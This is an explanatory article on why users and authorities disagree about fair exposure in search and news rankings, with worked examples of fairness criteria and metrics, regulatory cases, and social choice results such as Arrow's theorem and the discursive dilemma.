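# Why the users of a search or news system struggle to agree on one definition of fairness

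## What a ranking shares out, and what people mean by sharing it fairly

A ranking system is software that orders items for a user. Examples include search engines, news feeds, and recommenders that suggest songs or products. Each item comes from a provider, such as a news outlet, a seller, or an author. For decades, designers judged an order mainly by whether the items users were most likely to find relevant came first. Since the late 2010s, some computer scientists have also studied whether the order treats providers fairly. They have proposed many precise rules for judging this, known as fairness criteria, and the rules often conflict. Users of the same news feed can also have different but reasonable ideas of what a fair page looks like.

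### Why position matters

People pay most attention to the top of a list, which researchers call position bias. D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, gave people in the United States lists of ten news articles in random order and asked them to choose one. In a round with 204 participants, the top article got 17.8% of the clicks and the bottom article got 7.8%. Because the order was random, the quality of the articles cannot explain the gap. Clicks also varied with the number of likes displayed. Articles with the most likes got 21% of the clicks and those with the fewest got 7.2%. On one of the four topics, climate change, the effect of position was too weak to tell from chance.

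Only one article can come first in a ranking. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022) compares positions in a list to rivalrous goods, which one person can have only if another goes without. A high position can bring an outlet subscriptions, advertising income or reputation, but the other outlets on the page lose whatever attention it gains. They are competing for exposure, the field's term for the share of users' attention that an item or group of items receives because of its position.

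The total that a ranking shares out can change too. Google often shows an AI-written summary, which sits above all other results according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) compared English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in German and French, and found that the summaries cut monthly search traffic to the English versions by about 5%. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) found that adding AI answers to one news archive's search tool led readers to open the cited articles more often and the ordinary results less often, so a citation in such an answer is also worth competing for.

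### Fair to whom

Fairness to users concerns how well a system serves different people. Ekstrand and colleagues describe a study of a search system that satisfied older users better than younger ones. When the researchers compared only similar queries, the gap almost disappeared, which suggested that younger users' queries were harder to answer. Engineers can improve the results for those queries without making results worse for older users, so Ekstrand and colleagues advise caution about methods that close such gaps by making the better results worse.

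A ranking can't avoid trade-offs between providers, because moving one article up moves another down. Users disagree about what makes a news page fair, but their dispute is about fairness to providers, because the outlets are the ones that gain or lose.

A criterion can also apply to individual items or to groups of them. Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika (2021), in *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations*, distinguish individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar items, from group fairness, which compares how groups of items fare. Individual fairness goes back to the old maxim that like cases should be treated alike. In ranking, "alike" usually means equally relevant. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (2020) finds that several of the measures it reviews share the idea that, for a given query, equally relevant items should get the same exposure.

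### Measuring exposure

To compare groups, researchers need a number for each position. A common choice gives the item at rank *r* the weight

w(r) = 1 / log₂(1 + r).

The weight is 1 at the top and falls steeply at first, then slowly. An item's share of exposure is its weight divided by the total weight on the page, and a group's share is the sum of its items' shares. The figures for a page of six items are as follows.

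| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.000 | 0.631 | 0.500 | 0.431 | 0.387 | 0.356 |
| Share of exposure | 30.3% | 19.1% | 15.1% | 13.0% | 11.7% | 10.8% |

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) still use this weight in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, but it is a convention, and real attention can differ from it. On a page of ten items, the formula gives the top item 22.0% of the exposure and the bottom item 6.4%. The clicks D'Ignazi and colleagues recorded were spread more evenly, although a click is only a rough sign of attention. Layout also affects attention. *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (2026) reports that assumptions about attention drawn from web search fail for carousels, the rows of items users swipe through.

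Exposure is also only a stand-in for what providers want. Tu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Equity vs. Equality*, point out that an established brand may care most about sales while a new one wants to be seen, so equal exposure can benefit them unequally. Similarly, a local newspaper may need subscribers in its own town more than readers elsewhere. Most of the literature still uses exposure because a system can calculate it from the page alone.

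### Fairness of exposure and equity of attention

Two papers from 2018 shaped much of the field today. In one of them, *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, Singh and Joachims (2018) argued that ranking systems have a responsibility to the items they rank as well as to their users, because they allocate scarce exposure. They define relevance as a probability. An applicant has a relevance of 0.77 if 77% of the employers making a given search would find that applicant relevant.

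The paper's leading example has six job applicants. Three men have relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, so the groups' averages differ by only 0.03. Sorting by relevance puts the men in the top three places, where they get 64% of the exposure. The women get 36%, about 45% less than the men. (The paper gives the gap as 30%, which is closer to the difference between the two groups' average weights, 0.71 and 0.39.)

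Singh and Joachims built a method that accepts different fairness rules as input and finds the most useful way of ranking that obeys the chosen rule. It usually mixes several orders, showing each with a set probability, so that the rule holds on average over many visits.

Singh and Joachims tested two fairness rules on 25 news articles, 15 from one source and 10 from another. When the articles were sorted by relevance alone, the smaller source's first article appeared at rank 5. A rule giving both sources equal average exposure per article moved it up to rank 1 or 2. A rule giving exposure in proportion to relevance changed almost nothing, because the original order already came close to meeting it. The same ranking was therefore very unfair under the first rule but close to fair under the second. Singh and Joachims conjecture that no single definition of a fair ranking exists and that the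 right one depends on the application.

*Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) starts from individuals and proposes that each ranked person or item should receive attention in proportion to its relevance. A single ranking can rarely achieve this, because two equally relevant items cannot occupy the same rank, and attention drops from one rank to the next however close the items are in relevance. Biega and colleagues therefore add up attention and relevance over a series of rankings and ask that the ratio of the two totals be the same for every item. An item that has received too little attention moves up in later rankings, within a limit on how much usefulness any one ranking may lose.

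Ekstrand and colleagues describe a weakness in this approach. Because the two totals are separate, a system could balance them by showing an item for the wrong queries. For example, it might make up for the attention a local paper's council report had missed by showing the report to people searching for football scores.

Biega and colleagues also allow for cases where everyone should get equal attention, regardless of relevance. One is a ranking that people suspect of bias and cannot confidently correct. Another is a list that answers no query, such as the candidates on an election information site.

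### Three criteria

Kırnap, Diaz and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments*, set out three common targets for how much a group should receive. Applied to exposure, they give three criteria:

- the equal-shares criterion: each group of providers should receive the same exposure;
- the count criterion: each group's exposure should be proportional to the number of items it has;
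- the relevance criterion: each group's exposure should be proportional to the total relevance of its items.

The equal-shares criterion requires every group to receive the same total exposure. The count criterion requires a group's exposure to be proportional to its number of items, and the relevance criterion requires it to be proportional to the sum of those items' relevance scores.

Equal shares suits people who see the groups as distinct voices, each of which should be heard however much it publishes. The count criterion suits people who think every article has the same claim to exposure. The relevance criterion suits people who want exposure to depend on what users find useful.

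Each also has an awkward consequence. Equal shares give a group with one article as much as a group with a hundred, and the result depends on where someone draws the line between groups. The count criterion ignores quality. Singh and Joachims show that in a variant of their job example, with the women's relevance cut to 0.03 or less, a rule of this type would still produce the same ranking, even though roughly every second applicant would be of little interest to employers. The relevance criterion needs accurate relevance scores, but systems often learn these from clicks, which depend partly on position. Under both the count and the relevance criterion, an outlet can increase the share its group is due by splitting one story into two.

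The literature uses different names for these criteria. Singh and Joachims use "demographic parity" for equal average exposure per item, which is the count criterion. Ekstrand and colleagues restate that rule with group totals instead of averages, which makes it the equal-shares criterion. Singh and Joachims' "disparate treatment" constraint is the relevance criterion, because it divides a group's average exposure by its average relevance and the number of items cancels out.

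### Six articles on one page

Suppose a search for news about a planned hospital closure returns six articles. Four come from national outlets, with relevance scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Two come from local outlets, with scores of 0.5 each. Three users look at the page, each with a different one of the three criteria.

The equal-shares user thinks the local outlets should get 50% of the exposure, because they are one of two groups. The count user thinks they should get 33.3%, because they supplied two of the six articles. The relevance user thinks they should get 25%, because their articles' relevance scores add up to 1.0 and the national articles' scores add up to 3.0.

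A page of six articles allows only certain shares, because the two local articles must occupy two of the six ranks. The table gives the placement that comes nearest to each target, with the national articles filling the other ranks in order of relevance. The last column shows how much less useful each placement is to readers than the most useful order, which sorts all six articles by relevance. An order's usefulness is the sum of each article's relevance multiplied by the weight of its rank.

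| Criterion | Fair share for local outlets | Nearest placement | Share they receive | Usefulness of the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | ranks 1 and 2 | 49.4% | 87.8% |
| Count | 33.3% | ranks 2 and 3 | 34.2% | 96.2% |
| Relevance | 25% | ranks 4 and 5 | 24.7% | 99.7% |

Each page is fair to one user and unfair to the other two. The relevance user thinks the local articles get nearly twice what they deserve at ranks 1 and 2, while the equal-shares user thinks they get half of what they deserve at ranks 4 and 5. The middle page gives them almost 16 percentage points less than the equal-shares user considers fair and 9 points more than the relevance user does.

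None of the three users wants the page sorted by relevance alone. That order puts the local articles at ranks 5 and 6, where they get 22.5% of the exposure, which is too little even by the relevance criterion.

Showing different pages on different visits removes the rounding error. If the local articles appear at ranks 2 and 3 on 58% of visits and at ranks 2 and 4 on the rest, their share averages exactly one third, which satisfies the count user. A similar mixture reaches 25%. No mixture reaches 50%, since the top two ranks together hold only 49.4%. The count user and the relevance user still disagree, though, because different mixtures satisfy them.

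Changing the order between visits does more for individual fairness. The two local articles are equally relevant, yet the one at rank 1 gets 30.3% of the exposure and the one at rank 2 gets 19.1%. The equal-shares user compares groups and so doesn't object, but anyone who wants equally relevant articles treated alike would. Swapping the two on every second visit would meet that objection by giving them equal exposure on average.

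Some of these figures depend on choices that the users may never have considered. If attention fell less steeply than the formula assumes, the local articles' share would vary less from page to page, and with even attention they would get one third wherever they were ranked. If the six articles came from six outlets and each outlet counted as its own group, equal shares would give every outlet a sixth, so the two local ones would again have a third between them. Kırnap and colleagues' version counts relevant items instead of adding up scores, so its result depends on the score an article needs to count as relevant. If an article needs 0.5, all six qualify and the local outlets deserve a third, but if it needs 0.6, the local outlets deserve nothing.

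Li and colleagues likewise point out that changing the target can change which of two systems looks fairer. So when a company reports that its news feed has become fairer, it is using one criterion, and some of its users may hold another.

### What it would mean for users to approve

The three users share one system, which has to put the six articles in some order, and an outlet's exposure is the total over everyone who sees the page. A real system has millions of users, each with some idea of fairness, perhaps a vague one. Its operator would like a criterion that all of them can accept, but "accept" can mean at least three things.

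The most demanding form of agreement is unanimity, which requires every user to accept the criterion. Nobody then has to live with a rule they reject, but a single objector can block any proposal. The system still has to show a page while the users argue, so in practice a veto keeps the existing rule in place. The three users cannot agree if each insists on a favourite criterion, but they might if each asks only for one they can tolerate.

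A criterion could instead win by majority if more than half of the users prefer it to each alternative. In the example, every criterion is the first choice of one user in three, so a majority would have to depend on second choices. Even then there may be no winner, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

The remaining possibility is that users agree in advance on a procedure for deciding, such as a vote, a panel, a court or a draw of lots, and treat the result as binding even when they would have chosen differently. This requires less agreement than settling on what is fair, but users must still agree on the procedure and on who may take part, and people who expect to lose under a procedure have a reason to reject it. A user who favors ranking by relevance and loses a vote they accepted may keep using the page while still thinking it unfair.

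## First view: experts, editors or the law should set the definition

One response to the disagreement is to have someone with the right knowledge or authority define a fair ranking, and to require the system to follow that definition whether or not its users would have chosen it. Companies already calculate profit this way, under accounting standards that few shareholders have read and without asking shareholders how profit should be defined.

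### The case for an authority

People who hold this view argue that a page is fair when it gives outlets what they deserve, and that readers' tastes can settle only whether it is enjoyable. Suppose most people searching for the hospital closure wanted the local papers at the bottom because they disliked the town. The papers would have good reason to call that unfair, however many readers wanted it.

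Providers also need a stable rule. A local paper deciding whether to hire a health reporter has to guess how much exposure the reporter's stories will get over the next few years. If the rule is public and changes rarely, the paper can plan around it, check whether the search engine follows it, and complain if it doesn't. A rule that followed users' opinions could change whenever the audience changed.

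The last argument is that most users never study the question. Even in the small example of six articles, the result depended on how steeply attention falls from rank to rank and on how someone defines the groups. An outlet's exposure also adds up over millions of pages, and each user sees only a few of them. Surveys can record what users think is fair, but someone with access to the system's logs can better tell what the system does.

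People who hold this view mainly because users lack knowledge will want researchers to define fairness. Those who want an enforceable rule will prefer a legal definition. Broadcasters have long left such judgments to editors.

### A technical standard

Researchers could choose one fairness metric, a formula that measures how far a ranking departs from a fairness criterion, and ask every system to report its score. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, which rewrites many of the field's metrics in a common notation, includes a flexible candidate called attention-weighted rank fairness:

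unfairness = Δ(ε, p̂).

Here ε is the share of exposure each group receives, p̂ is the share it should receive, and Δ measures the distance between the two. Anyone who can see the page can estimate ε, but someone has to choose p̂. The paper mentions several options: strict equality between groups, the make-up of the actual or potential providers, or the make-up of the providers whose items are relevant. These roughly match the equal-shares, count and relevance criteria, so someone has to settle the three users' disagreement before the metric can give a precise answer.

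A standards body usually cannot satisfy several fairness criteria at once. The best-known proofs concern prediction. In 2016, journalists and the makers of a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending disagreed about whether it was biased, and each side relied on a different metric. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, and separately Chouldechova, then proved that metrics of these kinds can rarely be satisfied at the same time.

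The same conflict appears if software labels articles as relevant or irrelevant. Suppose outlets A and B each supply 100 articles, of which 50 of A's and 20 of B's really are relevant. For both outlets, the software finds 80% of the relevant articles, and 80% of the articles it labels relevant deserve the label. It therefore labels 40 of A's articles correctly as relevant and 10 wrongly, against 16 and 4 for B. Those mistakes affect 10 of A's 50 irrelevant articles, or 20%, but only 4 of B's 80, or 5%. In general,

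false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s,

where p is the share of articles that are relevant, v is the share of "relevant" labels that are correct, and s is the share of relevant articles the software finds. If v and s are the same for two outlets but p differs, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the software makes no such mistakes or finds nothing. A label that is equally reliable for both outlets is a simple form of what statisticians call calibration, so calibration conflicts with equal error rates.

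Dividing exposure between two groups creates a similar conflict. A page can meet the equal-shares, count and relevance criteria at once only if both groups have the same number of items and the same total relevance. The hospital page meets neither condition, because the national outlets have twice as many articles as the local ones and three times the total relevance.

Even people who agree that relevance should matter can choose conflicting metrics. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* describes two that Singh and Joachims proposed. The exposed utility ratio compares each group's exposure per unit of relevance. The realized utility ratio makes the same comparison, but first multiplies each article's exposure by its relevance to roughly estimate how much useful reading it produces. The table applies both metrics to the hospital page, using the same position weights as before, and also gives a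 plain ratio of the groups' exposure. Each figure is the local result divided by the national one, so 1 is perfectly fair and a lower number means the local outlets get too little.

| Ranks of the local articles | Ratio of exposure | Exposed utility ratio | Realized utility ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.97 | 2.92 | 1.91 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 0.98 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.62 |

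Each page is within 3% of perfect on one metric and far from it on the other two. A researcher who chose the exposed utility ratio would leave the local articles at ranks 4 and 5, while one who chose the realized utility ratio would move them up to ranks 2 and 3. The rankings differ because the national articles are more relevant and produce more useful reading from the same exposure, so the local articles need extra exposure to catch up.

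Metrics also differ on whether a group can have too much exposure. FAIR, one of the metrics in the survey, checks only whether a chosen "protected" group is under-represented near the top. If the local outlets were that group, a page with them at ranks 1 and 2 would pass. Another family of metrics would penalize the same page for over-representing them. Whoever sets the standard therefore has to decide which group, if any, needs protection.

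Some metrics have more basic faults. In *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Rampisela (2025) found that researchers often adopt measures without analyzing their limits. Some measures have a best or worst score that no real set of recommendations can reach, and some can require dividing by zero. Rampisela labels another flaw "always-fair". She repairs several measures but classes some flaws as unresolvable.

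Similar problems arise with only six articles. The ratio of exposure cannot reach 1, because no order gives the local outlets half of it. A pairwise metric, which measures how often the more relevant of two articles ranks higher, cannot compare the two groups, because no local article on the page is more relevant than any national one.

Experts found these faults and have fixed several, so they are a weak argument against expert standards. The conflicts between criteria are a more serious problem, because two formulas can both work as intended and still favor different pages. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* describes fairness as a contested social construct and advises choosing goals and metrics for each application.

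### Editorial policy

Editors can make judgments that are hard to put into a formula. The BBC's editorial guidelines require "due impartiality", meaning impartiality that is "adequate and appropriate to the output", taking into account the subject and what audiences are likely to expect. In 2021 the BBC published machine learning principles that apply its editorial values to the systems that recommend its content. In these principles, the BBC also promises to "broaden, rather than narrow" its audience's horizons.

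An editor could use these principles to rank the hospital stories. If only the local papers had attended the public meetings about the closure, the editor might put one of their stories at the top despite its lower relevance score. But the principles do not specify how much exposure local reporting should get, or whether a broader page needs more regions, topics or political views. An engineer has to turn the policy into numbers, and two engineers could reasonably choose different ones.

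The BBC also mostly recommends its own programs and articles. Favoring one over another does not take readers from a rival company, whereas a search engine that ranks one newspaper above another takes readers from the lower-ranked one.

Public service media may be the most likely organizations to share an editorial definition, because they have similar duties to the public. In *Diversity of What?*, Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues (2024) tested this for diversity, a goal closely related to fairness between sources. They interviewed 12 people in business, editorial, product and technical roles at a Dutch broadcaster, a news organization and a library, all of which were developing or considering recommenders. Each person chose a diverse set of five from 15 items in their organization's catalog or potential catalog and explained their thinking aloud. The researchers kept the instructions vague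 so that people would reveal what they thought diversity meant.

Ideas of diversity varied greatly even within this small field, and Vrijenhoek and colleagues concluded that a standard concept was unlikely. They suggested that each organization instead explain clearly what diversity means in its own system.

The study is small, with only two people from the news organization, and the items on offer probably influenced which kinds of diversity people mentioned, so it cannot show how common each idea is. But it does show that professionals with similar public duties can disagree, so users' more limited knowledge does not fully explain why they disagree.

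Their review of earlier research cites the media scholar Van Cuilenburg, who in 1999 contrasted two standards for media diversity. Under "reflection", coverage should be proportional to what is relevant in society, while under "openness" all people and ideas should get equal attention. The relevance user and the equal-shares user disagree about the hospital page in much the same way.

The review also covers a 2019 study by Sørensen of nine European public service media organizations. Staff there valued diversity but were reluctant to rely on an algorithm instead of editorial control to achieve it. They said diversity had no formal definition because politicians, practitioners and users understood the term differently.

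### A legal duty

Legislators can impose a definition on companies that reject it. The EU's Digital Markets Act applies to gatekeepers, the large platforms that the European Commission has designated as important routes between businesses and their customers. Article 6(5) forbids them to treat their own services "more favourably, in ranking and related indexing and crawling" than similar services from other companies. Gatekeepers must also apply "transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions" to this ranking.

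On July 23, 2026, the European Commission found in *Case DMA.100193* (2026) that Google had broken this rule by favoring its own services over competitors' in Google Search. The services covered shopping, flights, trains, lodging, local places, translation, sports results and games. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), €460 million of the total fine was for this breach, and the rest concerned Google's app store. The Commission gave Google 60 days to comply.

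The article leaves several important words open to interpretation. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services in EU search*, a trade publication's account of the 153-page decision, explains how the Commission interpreted them. "Ranking" covers every form of relative prominence, including pictures, special boxes and interactive features. The Commission decided whether a service is "similar" to Google's by comparing the tasks the two perform, and rejected Google's argument that users must treat them as alternatives. It also held that it did not have to prove Google's conduct had harmed anyone.

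The decision shows that an authority can settle disputed terms without the consent of the company it regulates. But providers had to wait for the answers until about 28 months after the duty began to apply to Google in March 2024.

Even then, the Commission did not prescribe a particular page. PPC Land reports that Google could either give competitors' services the same prominence as its own or stop giving its own services extra prominence. CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), issued on the day of the decision by industry groups including Europe's railway association, welcomed the legal clarity but called the practical side of compliance "unresolved".

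Google introduced a new layout in Europe on September 8. *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes one specialized search engine at the top of the page, two more below it with fewer details, and then a row of hotels, airlines and restaurants. Google's algorithm still ranks the results. Google executive Nick Fox complained that the changes were "boosting online intermediaries at the expense of local businesses". Google has an obvious interest in criticizing the order to change its layout, and Stanciuc notes that every figure behind its claim of lower quality comes from Google.

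Fox's complaint still points to a gap in the rule, because a ban on favoring Google's own services does not determine how much exposure a hotel should get compared with a booking site. At the time of the decision, the Commission and Google were also still discussing how to apply the same principles to AI-written answers. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026), from late September, covers an appeal against a separate order about sharing search data.

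The rule would not settle the dispute over the hospital page either. None of the six articles comes from the search engine's owner, so the ban on favoring its own services does not affect their order. The words "fair and non-discriminatory" don't help much, because a search engine could publish any of the three criteria and apply it consistently. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, gives users of the largest platforms some choice over ranking.

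Section 94 of Germany's Interstate Media Treaty, in force since 2020, bars large intermediaries, such as search engines and social networks, from discriminating against journalistic content whose visibility they strongly influence. An intermediary discriminates if it systematically departs from its own published ranking criteria, for or against a particular provider, "without an objectively justified reason" (in translation). It also discriminates if the criteria themselves systematically and unfairly hinder such content. Usually only the affected provider can complain, but regulators can act on their own in obvious cases.

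The test of published criteria gives outlets some protection against arbitrary treatment. If a search engine announces that it ranks by relevance and then quietly demotes one newspaper, the newspaper has grounds for complaint. But another search engine could announce that it gives local and national outlets equal exposure, and it would pass the same test if it did so. Only the ban on unfair hindrance applies to the choice of criteria, and the treaty does not define "unfairly". A regulator would have to decide whether giving national outlets three times as much exposure unfairly hinders local ones or simply reflects what readers find relevant.

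### Choosing for a stated purpose

Supporters of an authority have a good reply to much of this. An authority can choose one purpose, state it openly and pick the criterion that fits. The Commission compared services by the tasks they perform because it was enforcing a law about access to digital markets. A public broadcaster might choose equal shares because it wants people in every region to hear their own press. In both cases providers get a rule they can plan around, and outsiders can check whether the ranking follows it. Conflicts between metrics also matter less, because the chosen metric only has to serve one purpose.

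However, this reply implies that expertise alone cannot identify the fair ranking. Researchers can work out which criterion best serves a stated purpose, but they cannot determine by measurement which purpose to choose. The hospital page could aim to give local and national reporting an equal voice, to give every article the same chance, or to reward what readers find relevant. These purposes lead to the three criteria the users already disagree about. An authority that picks one needs some right to do so, such as a mandate from an elected parliament, and understanding the formulas does not give a panel of researchers that right.

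The other arguments for an authority are also weaker than they first seem. Providers' need for stability is a reason to keep a rule for a long time, but a rule that users had voted for could be just as stable. Users' lack of technical knowledge is a reason to let specialists measure fairness, but a reader does not need to understand logarithms to have a view on whether local papers should get half of the attention.

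## Second view: no voting rule can turn users' definitions into one

If no expert or legislator has a clear right to choose the definition, the operator could ask the users and combine their answers. Skeptics doubt that this can work. Their case comes from social choice theory, which studies procedures, called aggregation rules, that turn many people's preferences or judgments into one collective result. Even well-informed users with clear and consistent views can produce a collective view that contradicts itself, and some of the theory's theorems apply to every possible voting rule.

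### A majority cycle

Suppose the three users of the hospital page each rank all three criteria, so that a vote can take account of their second choices.

| User | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-shares user | equal shares | count | relevance |
| Count user | count | relevance | equal shares |
| Relevance user | relevance | equal shares | count |

Each ranking is reasonable. The equal-shares user wants local outlets to get as much exposure as possible, and the count user wants their share to be as close as possible to a third. The relevance user wants exposure to reward quality. Failing that, this user would rather give the local and national press equal exposure than reward outlets for publishing more articles.

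Now the users vote on two criteria at a time. Equal shares beats count by two votes to one, because only the count user prefers count. Count beats relevance by two votes to one, because only the relevance user prefers relevance. But relevance beats equal shares by two votes to one, because only the equal-shares user prefers equal shares. This is a majority cycle. Whichever criterion the system adopts, two of the three users prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this problem in 1785, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014).

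Committees often choose between three options by voting on two of them and then voting between the winner and the third. Here the result depends on which two they vote on first.

| First vote | Winner | Opponent in the second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares or count | equal shares | relevance | relevance |
| Count or relevance | count | equal shares | equal shares |
| Relevance or equal shares | relevance | count | count |

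The criterion that enters last always wins. Because of this agenda effect, an operator who knew the users' rankings could get any of the three criteria adopted by choosing the order of the votes, and could truthfully report that a majority had supported the result. Putting only two criteria on the ballot would produce a clear majority, but whoever chose which criterion to leave out would determine the winner.

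Cycles may be uncommon. Three users can rank three criteria without ties in 216 ways, and only 12 of those produce a cycle. If all 216 were equally likely, a cycle would occur about 6% of the time. Real users do not rank criteria at random, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

### Arrow's theorem

A cycle might be a fault of pairwise majority voting that a cleverer rule could avoid. Condorcet and most later writers on voting studied particular rules one at a time. The economist Kenneth Arrow, who first published his result in 1950 in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, instead listed conditions that a rule should meet and asked which rules could meet them all. Applied to fairness criteria, the modern versions of his conditions are:

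- Unrestricted domain: the rule must give a result however users rank the criteria. If users can rank criteria as equal, one user can rank three criteria in 13 ways and three users can produce 2,197 combinations.
- Social ordering: the result must rank the criteria from best to worst, perhaps with ties but never in a cycle.
- Unanimity: if every user prefers count to relevance, the collective ranking must put count above relevance.
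- Non-dictatorship: no user's preferences may always prevail regardless of what everyone else wants.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of count and relevance must depend only on how users rank those two, and not on where they put equal shares.

Pairwise majority voting meets every condition except social ordering. Arrow proved that with at least three options and two people, no rule can meet all five. The rules he considered use only rankings, because he saw no meaningful way to compare the strength of different people's preferences.

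Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) note in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that a similar theorem covers rules that choose only a single winner or a set of acceptable options. An operator who needs only a winner, not a full ranking, therefore still faces a similar limit.

The economist James Buchanan made a different objection in 1954. He thought Arrow was wrong to expect a group to have consistent preferences, as if it were one person. Arrow replied that if a group's preferences were inconsistent, its choice would depend on the path it took. The three orders of voting on the hospital page illustrate Arrow's point.

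### Why the conditions clash

A ranking of the three criteria can be written as answers to three yes-or-no questions, one for each pair of criteria. In *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, Livson and Prokopenko (2025) extend a proof that encodes rankings this way. The three users would answer as follows.

| | Is equal shares better than count? | Is count better than relevance? | Is relevance better than equal shares? |
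|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-shares user | yes | yes | no |
| Count user | no | yes | yes |
| Relevance user | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Of the eight possible sets of answers, six match the six possible rankings, and the other two, three yeses and three noes, form cycles. The majority answers yes to all three questions even though no single user does. Independence requires a rule to settle each question separately, which makes it hard to prevent a cycle.

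The usual proof of Arrow's theorem shows that only a rule that gives one person all the power can always prevent this. A group of users is decisive if the collective ranking puts one criterion above another whenever everyone in the group does. Suppose the equal-shares user and the count user are decisive together. Both prefer count to relevance, so the collective ranking must put count above relevance. If it puts equal shares above relevance, the equal-shares user has overruled the other two, who both prefer relevance. If it puts equal shares level with relevance or lower, equal shares is also below count, and the count user has overruled the other two, who both prefer equal shares to count.

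Either way, one user has overruled everyone else on one pair of criteria. Independence means that user wins on that pair whenever everyone else disagrees with them, no matter what anyone thinks of the remaining criterion.

This power extends to other pairs. Suppose the equal-shares user can put equal shares above relevance against the others' wishes. This user ranks equal shares first, relevance second and count third, while the other two put relevance first. The rule must put equal shares above relevance because of this user's power, and relevance above count because everyone agrees. It must therefore put equal shares above count. The other two could have ranked equal shares and count in either order, so the equal-shares user can also put equal shares above count regardless of their views. Similar steps cover every other pair, which makes this user a dictator.

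Unanimity makes the whole audience of a news feed a decisive group. Applying the same argument to blocs of users instead of individuals shows that some smaller group within the audience is also decisive, and repeating this step leads to a single decisive person.

Adding more criteria to the ballot doesn't help. Livson and Prokopenko prove that any rule meeting the other four conditions will, for some combination of rankings, produce a cycle that runs through every option. If only three of five criteria form a cycle, another may still beat them all, but in a cycle through all five, each criterion loses to another.

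### Strategic voting

Arrow's theorem takes users' rankings as given, but an operator has to ask for them, and users may have a reason to answer dishonestly. Suppose the operator announces a vote between equal shares and count, followed by a vote between the winner and relevance. If everyone votes honestly, equal shares wins the first vote and relevance wins the second, which is the worst result for the user who ranks equal shares first. That user can get their second choice, count, by voting for it in the first round, because count then beats both equal shares and relevance.

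Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Satterthwaite (1975) both proved what is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If a voting rule always picks a single winner without using chance, and at least three options can win, then it either has a dictator or sometimes lets a person get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Gibbard treated voting as a game in which people can send any kind of message, so his result also covers ballots that ask for scores or grades.

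One user among millions can rarely change the result, and would need a good idea of how the others will vote. Organized campaigns are a more serious risk. Every outlet on the hospital page gains from one criterion or another and can ask its readers to support it. The operator could not easily tell such a campaign from a real change of opinion.

The operator can remove the incentive to lie by drawing one user at random and adopting that person's favorite criterion, since nobody then gains by naming a different one. But that person's choice would then apply to millions of other users.

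### The discursive dilemma

An operator could avoid rankings by asking users simpler questions about a page. Suppose the local articles are at ranks 4 and 5, where they get 24.7% of the exposure. The users consider three statements, and all agree that the third is true exactly when both of the others are.

| | "Local outlets are under-exposed" | "Such gaps should be corrected" | "This page must be re-ranked" |
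|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-shares user | yes | yes | yes |
| Count user | yes | no | no |
| Relevance user | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The count user sees a gap but expects such gaps to even out over many searches. The relevance user thinks gaps should be corrected but sees none here, since 24.7% is almost exactly the 25% this user considers fair. Each user is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for re-ranking the page and a majority also opposes re-ranking it.

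List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts with several judges. For example, two of three judges may find that a contract was valid, and two may find that the defendant broke its terms, but only one finds both and holds the defendant liable.

With more premises, everyone can reject a conclusion even though majorities accept every premise. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the measure would work and that the loss of pay is bearable. Yet all three vote against the sacrifice, because each rejects a different premise.

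The result of a survey about a news feed could therefore depend on its questions. A company that asked users about the two principles would conclude that they want the page re-ranked, but one that asked about the page itself would conclude that they don't.

List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They consider rules that accept any combination of consistent individual judgments, treat all people alike and treat all statements alike. No such rule can guarantee a collective view that is complete and consistent and includes everything that follows from it.

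In their proof, a rule that treats all people and all statements alike can judge a statement only by how many people accept it. Two of the three users accept that local outlets are under-exposed, two accept that such gaps should be corrected, and two accept that the page need not be re-ranked. The rule must therefore accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting them is contradictory, and so is rejecting them, because the page would then be re-ranked while both reasons for doing so were denied. Adding pairs of users with opposite views extends the argument to any larger odd number of people. With an even number, half can favor re-ranking and half oppose it, and the rule would have to accept both positions or neither. In a companion paper, also titled *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit find that this theorem and Arrow's are related but that neither follows trivially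 from the other.

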